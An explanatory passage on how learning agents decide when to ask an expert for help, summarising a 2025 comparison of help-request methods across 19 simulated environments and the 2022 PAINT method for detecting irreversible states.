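### Learning when to ask

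Real agents have to use imperfect detectors to decide when to ask for help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. At each step, either the agent or an expert program takes control, and each step by the expert carries a fixed penalty. The agent trains without the expert and then faces altered or harder tasks.

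Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds without access to the expert or the new tasks. They trained a weaker version of the agent on fewer tasks and used the fully trained agent as the expert. These thresholds usually worked nearly as well as thresholds chosen under the real test conditions.

No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 environments, scores based on the agent's confidence in its actions did significantly better than the novelty detector, Deep SVDD. In CoinRun, the game with the misplaced coin, Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because more of them came early in a level, before the agent had made its mistake.

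Requests for help can be timed better. When Danesh and colleagues trained a policy for asking directly on the new tasks with the expert present, results improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. Such a policy usually did better if it received the raw observations, and not just the agent's internal features or action probabilities. But learning when to ask by trial and error is dangerous if one missed request can cause irreversible harm.

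Another approach is to recognise situations that the agent can't get out of by itself. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes PAINT, which learns to detect and avoid irreversible states and calls for a person when it ends up in one. This reduces how often somebody has to reset a training robot, for example after it has pushed an object out of reach. But PAINT needs thousands of labels that mark states as reversible or not, and it calls for help only after the irreversible step has happened.
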